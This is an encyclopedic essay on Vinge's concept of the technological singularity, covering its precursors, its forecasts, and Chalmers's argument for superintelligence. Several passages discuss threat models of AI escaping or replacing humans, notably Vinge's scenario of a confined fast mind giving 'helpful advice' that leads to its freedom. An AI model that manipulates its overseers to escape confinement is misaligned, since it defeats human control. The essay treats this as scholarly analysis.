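# The technological singularity: Vinge's definition and the changing relationship between humans and machines

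## Where the idea came from and what its terms mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive events and earlier ways of predicting the future stop working. The name and the most influential version of the idea come from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and novelist. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create such an intelligence within about thirty years and that a "Posthuman era" would follow.

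In this literature, superhuman intelligence means intelligence that surpasses the best human minds across intellectual work. Vinge allowed that it might arise in a computer, in a network together with its users, in a person working through a very close interface with a computer, or in a biologically improved brain.

People often use the word "singularity" more loosely, for a new phase of evolution in which machines matter more than human abilities. That is a different and much easier condition to meet. An airline cannot run its timetable without scheduling software, yet nobody thinks the software is smarter than the staff. Machine significance, the degree to which outcomes depend on what machines do rather than on what humans can do, can rise for decades without superhuman intelligence appearing.

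### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, often because its values grow without bound nearby. For example, $1/x$ eventually exceeds any given number as a positive $x$ shrinks towards zero, and it is undefined at zero.

A quantity that changes over time can also have a singularity. Suppose it follows $y = 1/(16 - t)$, with $t$ in years. It doubles in the first 8 years, again in the next 4, then in 2, then in 1. The intervals keep halving and add up to 16 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 16, when the formula would require dividing by zero. In exponential growth, each doubling takes as long as the last, so the quantity is finite at every date and never reaches a singularity, however steep the curve gets.

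Writers on the singularity often say "exponential" when their argument needs a curve that rises to infinity at a finite time. An exponential curve never does this, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but he also expected intelligent entities to create still more intelligent ones at shorter and shorter intervals, which is closer to the curve the argument needs, provided the intervals shrink fast enough. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and also that the transition was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point.

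The standard example of a singularity in physics is at the centre of a black hole. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that space-time is infinitely curved there. Physicists mostly interpret the infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies, not as a description of something real. A surface called the event horizon surrounds the centre. No light escapes from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see what happens within.

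Vinge took his image from physics. In a 1983 passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints, he wrote that the coming transition would be as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". A black hole's horizon blocks the view, while theory fails at its centre. Vinge's metaphor combines the two, and his argument uses both, claiming that existing models of the future will fail and that nobody living before the transition can see past that point. Neither idea requires anything to become infinite, so a person could accept the physical metaphor and reject the mathematical one, expecting progress to level off eventually at a height that present-day humans cannot picture.

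That ambiguity has let the term take on many meanings. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind long-range predictions about AI, Fisher and Severini (2025) cite a count of at least nine overlapping theories of the singularity. They consider the most consequential to be a runaway among superintelligent machines, a merger of human biology with machine intelligence, and the "event-horizon" that such developments would create.

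### Accelerating history and evolving machines

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), for the American Mathematical Society's bulletin. In it, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

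This sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often present it as von Neumann's own statement. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on the possibility that humanity might lose interest in science and turn to entirely different things. The singularity sentence has no quotation marks, so it is not certain which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The sentence is about the pace of technology and its effect on human life, and it does not mention intelligent machines. The surrounding paragraph is about whether a civilisation will go on valuing abstract thought.

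Vinge thought von Neumann had "normal progress" in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that both ideas involved an unknowable future, but for different reasons. The familiar claim that Vinge's idea descends from von Neumann's therefore rests partly on their use of the same word.

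The American historian Henry Adams proposed acceleration as a law of history in 1904, before Ulam's obituary. According to Fisher and Severini, Adams started from the rate at which coal output doubled, treated that rate as typical of technology in general, and called the result a "Law of Acceleration". By 1909 he had extended the law to human thought, which he believed to advance as regularly as a body in motion, and he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Steady doubling gives no such date, for the reason set out above, and coal output is narrow evidence for a law of thought. Still, Adams's forecast shared its main elements with later ones, which also extrapolated a measured trend far ahead to a specific year.

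Adams did not cast machines as rivals to humans. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, had done so four decades earlier in *Darwin Among the Machines* (Butler, 1863), a letter to the Christchurch *Press* signed Cellarius. Butler applied Darwin's new theory to machinery. He suggested that human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals: people keep and improve the useful ones, and clocks give rise to watches as one species gives rise to another. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He recommended destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

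It is hard to tell how much of the letter is a joke. Butler himself saw a gap in its argument, because machines could not reproduce. Until they could, they would need people to build, fuel and repair them, and the interests of the two "races" would be inseparable. He knew that machinery already helped to make machinery, but thought full mechanical reproduction was very remote. He also expected it to take ages for machines to succeed humans, with no sudden break.

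Two years later the *Press* printed a second piece by Butler, "Lucubratio Ebria", which rejected the first. He now described machines as extra limbs, and called it a mistake to treat them as living things and foresee their triumph over mankind. The stick extended the arm, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. On this view the human organism develops through its machines, and a person with more of them is a more highly organised being. By 1865 Butler had argued both that machines would succeed us and that they are parts of us, without any new evidence about machines in between.

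### Tool, partner and successor

Butler's second piece is a lively version of the ordinary assumption that machines are tools. The person decides what to do and the machine helps do it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described this relationship more exactly in order to describe one that went beyond it. He borrowed the phrase "mechanically extended man" for the older systems, in which the human operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the mechanical parts only extended the arm or the eye.

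Some systems of Licklider's day had already moved away from that pattern, in a direction he disliked. In large computer-centred control systems, the remaining operators mainly did jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate, and they helped the machines more than the machines helped them. Licklider thought of these systems as failed attempts at full automation. They are also an early case of high machine significance without high machine intelligence.

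He proposed instead that the machine be a partner, and took the model from biology. The fig tree depends on a single kind of insect for pollination, and the insect's larvae depend on the fig for food. A human and a computer could form a similar pair because they are good at different things. Humans would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models and test them against data, do calculations, plot graphs and retrieve records.

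His evidence for the value of this was modest. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours putting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. But the figure mattered less than the effect of clerical work on his choices. He noticed that, to an embarrassing extent, he chose what to attempt based on whether the clerical work was feasible, not on what he was intellectually capable of. A close enough partnership would therefore change which questions people asked, as well as how fast they answered them.

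Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", but before then he foresaw a "fairly long interim" in which humans and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances, with humans setting the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much significant military thinking alone before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. So wide a range hardly counts as a forecast, since the partnership could be a brief transition or could last so long that, for any practical purpose, it is the future.

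I. J. Good, a British mathematician, gave the idea of machines as successors to humans its modern form. The idea was already in circulation. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip human powers and eventually "to take control". Good added a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

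The better-known statement is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that Vinge later reprinted, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make. This closes the gap in Butler's letter, since machines that design machines no longer depend on people to improve them. Whether each generation could build the next easily enough for a runaway to follow is an empirical question that the definition does not settle.

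Good hoped for a tool of unlimited power rather than a successor to humankind. He thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he said it would be the last invention humans need make only if it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. In 1959 he had written that the outcome might be utopia or extermination and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. Vinge disagreed that such a machine would remain a tool, writing that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He assumed that greater intelligence brings independence of purpose, while Good assumed the opposite.

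### Vinge and his two founding texts

Vinge (1944–2024) earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000 to write full-time. His fiction won several Hugo Awards, a leading prize in science fiction. He wrote about enhanced intelligence as early as 1966, in "Bookworm, Run!", a story in which a direct link connects a brain to a computer's stores of information. His novella *True Names* (1981) was among the first works to portray what later writers called cyberspace.

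Vinge said in the 2001 interview that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that things would be very different soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. He developed the idea in a column of about 900 words, published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In it, he remarked that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and keep the world intelligible.

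Ten years later NASA asked Vinge for a talk, and he presented the longer paper at its VISION-21 symposium, held on 30 and 31 March 1993. The *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly different version that winter. In the paper he again discussed his precursors, including Good and von Neumann, whose views he knew through Ulam. He also added several distinct routes to superhuman intelligence that were not in the column, some of which involve humans and computers working together. According to Fisher and Severini, the paper also makes a new claim about society, that competition would drive people to build such machines whatever the danger.

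Those routes complicate the link between the singularity and the relationship of humans to machines. A change in that relationship could produce a singularity, follow from one, or do neither. In Good's argument the relationship changes first, since the runaway starts when people hand over the work of design. Vinge mostly reverses the order, with superhuman intelligence arriving and humans losing their central place as a result, but if the intelligence grows out of a close human–computer pairing, the relationship is itself the cause. Neither Butler's slow succession nor a Licklider partnership that lasts five centuries requires a break in history.

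## What Vinge meant by the singularity

Vinge usually gave his definition of the singularity and his forecast of it together, so the two are easy to mistake for one claim. The definition describes what kind of event would count as a singularity, while the forecast is his guess about when it will come and how fast it will unfold. Someone could accept the definition but find the dates absurd, or expect superhuman intelligence by 2030 but doubt that it would change much for decades.

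### The definition

The 1983 column contains the simplest version of the idea. In the passage reprinted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge wrote, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", and he called what would follow an "intellectual transition" that would carry the world far beyond human understanding. The passage describes only a cause, greater intelligence, and an effect, people's inability to follow events. It does not mention computers or a curve of technological progress, and it gives no date other than "soon".

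In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the version of his paper that he gave to NASA, Vinge (1993) added that the change would be "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth" and that people would have to discard their existing models of the world when it came. He also added an explanation of how it would happen, through a runaway acceleration of progress. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which tests a solution by letting creatures live or die. Humans can test solutions by imagining what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations much faster still would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the other animals. They could also create even more intelligent minds, each in less time than the last.

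Vinge wrote in one place that superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity" and in another that the intellectual runaway is, so it is unclear whether the runaway is part of the definition or a prediction about what superhuman minds would do. Superhuman intelligence could exist without a runaway if, for example, someone built a machine cleverer than any person, and that machine found its own successor as hard to design as its designers had found it.

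In 1998, Vinge more or less settled whether runaway progress was part of his definition of the singularity. The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did so, and after Vinge replied, they all joined a two-week open discussion on a mailing list (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the word "verticality" for an extremely steep rise in the pace of progress. Vinge answered that verticality was "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence", so he expected runaway progress but did not define the singularity by it.

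In a message to the list, which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) reproduce, Vinge then reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would lead to progress qualitatively less understandable than past advances. He left everything else about the posthuman world open. Hanson, who had wanted a specific theory to examine, gave up. He took Vinge to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and to be offering his dramatic opinions about dates and speed separately from the concept, without defending them.

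Hanson had a point, since so thin a definition is hard to test. But it does exclude some futures, including one in which advanced machines are everywhere. In the NASA paper, Vinge described how the world might look without a singularity. Computer hardware would improve until engineers could no longer automate the design work needed for further gains, and then it would level off. People would have superb digital devices and would probably regard the period as a golden age, but nothing would ever "wake up". He compared this to a forecast by the biologist Gunther Stent, who saw the golden age as also the end of progress.

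### The dates and the speed

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the previous thirty years, so Vinge named specific years to keep his own deadline from moving.

Vinge based his window mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. He reported the range of opinion at a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. A minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. Most participants agreed with the roboticist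 Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032, nearly the same as Vinge's window.

If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows a thousandfold in about fifteen years and ten-billionfold in about fifty. If the larger increase is needed, the hardware would not be ready until the early 2040s. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky enough that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. If so, the later part of Moravec's range would push the event past 2030, and it is a little surprising that Vinge did not allow more time.

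Vinge gave a looser timeline in *Singular Visionary*, Kelly's interview with him in *Wired* from about 1995. He said that if his ideas were true, the singularity would happen within fifty years, or by about 2045. If they were not, fifty years would probably be long enough to show in detail why it could not happen.

Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. It might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. A day or two later, or a month or two, the world might already be posthuman. Vinge inferred all this from the runaway growth in intelligence, without offering any calculation, and admitted that he had only analogies for what came afterwards.

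### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

The 1993 paper lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. The familiar one is a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any human. Vinge thought the real controversy was whether a machine could equal a human mind at all. If it could, he had "little doubt" that people could build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion, disagreed. He found human-level AI fairly plausible and the step beyond it much more remote. Vinge replied that in his experience most people found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it. They never resolved the disagreement.

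A second route is a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. The people are parts of the superhuman mind, and none of them has to become cleverer. Vinge thought the internet was moving faster than the other projects he discussed and might bring about the singularity first. His evidence was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity if administrators had not had help from Usenet's "group mind". Usenet is a reasonable example of a network solving problems that its members could not solve alone, but it falls well short of an entity that "wakes up".

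In the third case, the interface between an individual and a computer becomes so intimate that one can reasonably regard the user as superhumanly intelligent. Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it very likely easier than building a mind from nothing. He also thought it had begun, since a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could "probably max any written intelligence test in existence", though he did not say that anyone had tried. The meaning of such a score would depend on whether it was credited to the person or to the person and computer together, and intelligence tests are designed to score a person alone.

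Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. This is the only one of the four possibilities that Vinge did not link to progress in computer hardware, and the resulting mind might contain no machine.

Only the network and the intimate interface depend on a change in the relationship between humans and machines, and in both cases people would be part of the resulting intelligence. If the singularity came through a superhuman computer or an improved brain, people could go on treating machines as equipment until it happened. So nobody can tell from Vinge's definition alone whether humans would lose out, become components of the new intelligence, or benefit from it.

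### Fast minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhuman intelligence while disagreeing with Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology. Drexler thought people could confine a superhuman device and use its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined at home with a limited data connection to masters who thought a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought took about half a minute of the masters' time. Over years of subjective time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. Vinge called a mind like this, human in quality but far faster, weakly superhuman. He thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own thought.

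A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human mind in kind, not just in speed, though Vinge could not say precisely how. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of experience, although he allowed that rewiring it first might make a difference. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, because he thought the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the singularity.

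It is much less clear that a human mind has the same sort of ceiling as a dog's, because a person with a thousand years could use writing, mathematics and other people's discoveries. Hanson argued in 1998 that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels of thought at least in a general way, perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition.

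Vinge gave examples of both kinds elsewhere. In the discussion that Finney and colleagues collected, he considered uploads, which are copies of human brains running as software. An upload that simply ran faster would be only weakly superhuman. It would in a sense seem superhuman to outsiders, but it would not become much greater within itself. For the strong kind, he imagined minds that communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to fit the problem. By 1998 he also imagined something tamer, a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. The part that made decisions might be no deeper than a person, but the organisation beneath it would be vastly more complicated than anything in a human head.

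The distinction helps clarify Vinge's remark that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be no one's tool. His comparison of humans to rabbits suggests that the point depends on strong superhumanity. But the argument about confinement requires only speed, so even a mind that was merely fast would be hard to keep as a tool. That argument also assumes that the machine wants to escape, and Vinge and Good differed on this. A very fast mind that cared only about answering questions would have no reason to leave. Vinge considered building in obedience through rules like Isaac Asimov's for his fictional robots, and he found the prospect attractive. A willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities could satisfy the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. But he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that competition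 would favour more dangerous models.

### What Vinge changed between 1998 and 2010

Vinge acknowledged that the name had misled people. In a 1998 reply to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, he agreed that his version did not imply that anything would become infinite. He told another commentator that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness, and that he liked "the transcendence" as a substitute, except for its religious associations. He repeated the denial in two talks in 2005. At the Accelerating Change conference that September, Vinge (2005) said that a singularity in mathematics is a place where "some regularity property is lost", and not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. He thus gave up any claim to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but kept the idea that the rules change and that what lies beyond is harder to know.

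Vinge also considered how quickly a singularity might happen. In the 1998 discussion he distinguished between no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, and in September 2005 he defined the terms. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. Vinge saw reasons for hope if the takeoff was soft, but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he thought would be more like a natural disaster than a social change. He still considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely.

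This was a change from 1993, when abruptness seemed to be part of what made the event a singularity. If a soft takeoff counts, people living through one might reasonably disagree about whether it had started. In July 2026, Altman said that the world was in the singularity and that there was no single tipping point. Gradual change alone doesn't make his statement wrong, because Vinge's definition depends on whether greater-than-human intelligence exists.

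He also took the possibility that the singularity would never happen more seriously than his reputation suggests. Finney and colleagues record that in September 1998 he ranked a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computing as the most likely scenario. He ranked second a future with no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its machines as a single organism. Vinge expected a very gentle takeoff from Metaman, and recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 conference who thought it had happened centuries ago.

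For the second scenario Vinge invented a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under the Counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software, $S$, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, $H$:

$$S = k \log H$$

Each doubling of $H$ adds the same amount, $k \log 2$, to $S$. If hardware improved exponentially, software would then improve only linearly, and there would be no runaway. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. He called his own statement of it a bungle because he had not explained how to measure the effectiveness of software.

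In April 2005 Vinge (2005) presented the singularity to USENIX, an association of computing professionals, as one of four scenarios, and advised the audience not to "buy a single grand projection". In another scenario hardware progress levels off and programmers live with old software for ever, and in a third governments use computers for total law enforcement. For the remaining scenario, "The Machines Stop", Vinge observed that tiny computers had made ordinary goods very cheap but had also left civilisation dependent on a single technology. If semiconductors failed everywhere, very little else would work. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who could manage without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation even if they could not save many lives.

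Vinge (2007) opened *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, with a revised definition. The singularity would come when people "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". The words "or become" put human enhancement into the definition itself, whereas the 1993 paper listed it as one of the routes to the singularity. The second phrase makes the definition stricter, because a machine that was superhuman at almost everything would not qualify.

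Most of the talk was about other futures. They begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which large software projects fail so badly that demand for better hardware disappears, and Moore's law ends without having reached any physical limit. If humanity survives that century, it might return to nuclear stand-off and destroy itself in a single afternoon, settle into a long and peaceful golden age, or go through cycles of disaster and recovery. Vinge thought the cycles much more plausible than the golden age. He said he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

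A year later he wrote on the subject for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* lists five scenarios, any of which he thought could happen by 2030. Four match the routes he described in 1993. The fifth is Digital Gaia, in which the network of small processors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Unlike the internet scenario, it does not include people as part of the system. Vinge leaned towards a hard takeoff, picturing a research group that tries variations on its theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. Part of his evidence was how quickly the Slammer worm, a piece of malicious software, had spread across the internet. Slammer shows how fast an existing program can spread, but that is not evidence of how fast a program can become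 more intelligent.

In July 2010, Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that the singularity was on schedule and that he still expected it between 2005 and 2030. By 2010 he believed that one of the strongest arguments for expecting superhuman intelligence was the variety of projects that might lead to it, since hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on such projects, many without realizing where their work might lead.

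He was also more hopeful about what would become of people. He said machines might never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with living things, and that even machines that no longer depended on biology should welcome having humans around, because disasters can happen to any being and humans are "the all-purpose backup". He had said something similar in 2007, arguing that humans can function without massive connectivity. When his host, Stewart Brand, asked how long machines might be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them, Vinge answered, "About four hours." The argument offers humans rather weak protection, because machines could keep a backup population much smaller than eight billion and not leave it in charge.

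### How well the common summary fits

The singularity is commonly summarized as a new evolutionary phase in which the significance of machines outweighs human abilities. This captures the demotion of humans that Vinge had in mind. He wrote of "the passing of humankind from center stage", and he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs as the singularity approached, until only a small elite did truly productive work. He saw the growing significance of machines as a sign that the singularity might be on its way.

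Vinge's scenarios show that civilisation can depend on machines without a singularity. In "The Machines Stop", it depends on computers so completely that their failure could end it, yet they are ordinary microcontrollers with little or no intelligence. Vinge offered this scenario as an alternative to the singularity. His scenario of a world that uses old software for ever is similar, since it runs on machines for thousands of years without any of them surpassing a person.

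Several of Vinge's routes to the singularity also do not fit the common summary's division between machines and humans. A network that includes its users has human abilities inside it, and so does a person with a very close interface to a computer. An improved brain raises human abilities directly. If such a brain started to drive events, Vinge would call it the singularity, but it would not qualify under the common summary.

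"Evolutionary phase" is more accurate, but Vinge mostly used evolution as a comparison. He compared the size of the change to the rise of humankind, and later preferred to compare it to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago. Neither comparison implies that natural selection would produce the new minds. In his 1993 argument, selection is a slow process that thinking overtakes. He sometimes went further, telling Kelly that technology was "one with biology" and with the rise of multicellular life. In 2010 he asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era but left the question open, so calling the singularity a phase of evolution is a metaphor until someone answers it.

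Other writers have used the word for different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had taken part in the 1998 discussion, separated three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). The accelerating change school holds that technological advances speed up further advances along smooth curves, so one can predict roughly when new inventions will arrive. The event horizon school, where Yudkowsky placed Vinge, holds that the arrival of minds smarter than ours makes the future different in kind and, in the strong version, impossible to predict. The intelligence explosion school descends from Good and is about the feedback loop in which intelligence improves intelligence. Yudkowsky complained that people blend the three together although their strong versions conflict. For example, the strong event horizon claim rules out extending a hardware trend to predict life at the end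 of the century.

Vinge drew on all three. He used a hardware trend to date the singularity, a feedback loop to explain its speed, and a horizon to describe what lies beyond it. These uses are consistent because he did not project the trend past the horizon. When he had to choose in 1998, he kept superhuman intelligence and a mild form of the horizon, and dropped the rest as conjecture.

Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, distinguished nine meanings of the term in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2010): accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. Some of these exclude each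 other, since growth cannot both slow down and become infinite. Vinge's definition combines the emergence of superintelligence with the prediction horizon. The common summary is closest to the phase transition, which does not require smarter-than-human intelligence. Someone who says that the singularity has begun because machines now matter so much may therefore be right in the phase-transition sense, but that would not show that it has begun in Vinge's sense.

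### The forecast in late 2026

In March 1993, Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. That prediction failed, because by March 2023 no machine, network or enhanced person had surpassed the best human minds across intellectual work. Vinge also said he would be surprised if it arrived after 2030. As of October 2026, a little over four years remain until the end of 2030.

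One of the signs Vinge told people to watch for has appeared. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet on failure if building large systems remained a matter of deterministic software engineering, but that the singularity was probably coming if people with very powerful hardware turned to non-deterministic methods closer to biology. Developers of today's leading AI systems train large neural networks on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which is much closer to the second approach. This counts against the failure he feared most, in which programmers can find no use for better hardware. It does not establish that these systems are, or will become, superhuman.

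Judging the forecast in 2030 may be harder than the fixed dates suggest. A single computer that outperformed everyone at everything would be difficult to miss, but Vinge never said how one could tell that a network and its users had woken up. Damien Sullivan, whose message Finney and colleagues include, argued in 1998 that companies and markets already produce things that no single mind can grasp, and that the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments go. The 2007 wording would settle some such cases, since a company does not obviously surpass its members in every intellectual and creative dimension. By that standard, however, the singularity would still lie ahead even if a machine had taken over most of the world's research but wrote poor novels.

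## The view that machines will succeed humans

On this view, superhuman machines change the relationship between humans and machines once they are developed. People stop directing events because the machines have become better at it.

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose hardware estimates Vinge used, presented an optimistic version of this view in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would inherit human culture instead of human genes and take it further than people could. He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began with self-copying clay crystals. In this account, the crystals used carbon compounds, which eventually became better at copying themselves and replaced the crystals. Moravec thought culture could replace human genes in the same way, once machines could maintain and improve themselves without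 people.

Calling the machines children makes the replacement sound like an inheritance. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) was more guarded in *The Singularity*. He thought that replacing humans entirely would plausibly be bad from our own point of view, but that there was a case for calling it good from an impartial one, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. Someone who values people for other reasons has no cause to be consoled by their successors' intelligence.

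### Chalmers's argument

Moravec's picture assumes that machines will overtake people. Chalmers set out an argument that they will, divided into premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise is false. He used three terms. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

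1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, if no defeater intervenes, the world will have AI++ within a few centuries or so.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines could be a defeater. He doesn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because he would then be claiming only that AI++ will come unless something prevents it.

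AI+ would be enough for a singularity in Vinge's sense, provided it drove events. Chalmers used the word only for the runaway intelligence explosion Good described, so only he needed the third premise.

Chalmers supported the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently. Several philosophers and scientists have denied one of these steps. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be a conventional computer, and that Dreyfus and Penrose both allow that the brain may be some other kind of mechanism, which people might also build. John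 Searle and Ned Block objected that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers set this aside by defining intelligence through behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. A remaining objection is that something non-physical helps to control the brain and that nobody can copy it. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not consider the question entirely settled.

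He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. This argument is weaker if human intelligence needed an enormously improbable history, because the fact that it arose once would then be little evidence of how easily anyone could repeat it.

The second premise holds only if people first build AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible. Machine learning has since produced the leading AI systems, so the premise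 looks more plausible than it did in 2010.

Two possible objections to this view are that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence and that their ability to build minds stops at exactly the human level. Chalmers found neither very plausible. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote, gives a more specific reason for doubt. Where there is no good information about the desired outcome, AI models learn mostly from how humans act, and he thinks that learning from humans won't take them beyond human performance. Go programs surpassed the best human players, but they could learn from the result of each game. Acemoglu's objection is therefore strongest for work such as management, where success is much harder to judge.

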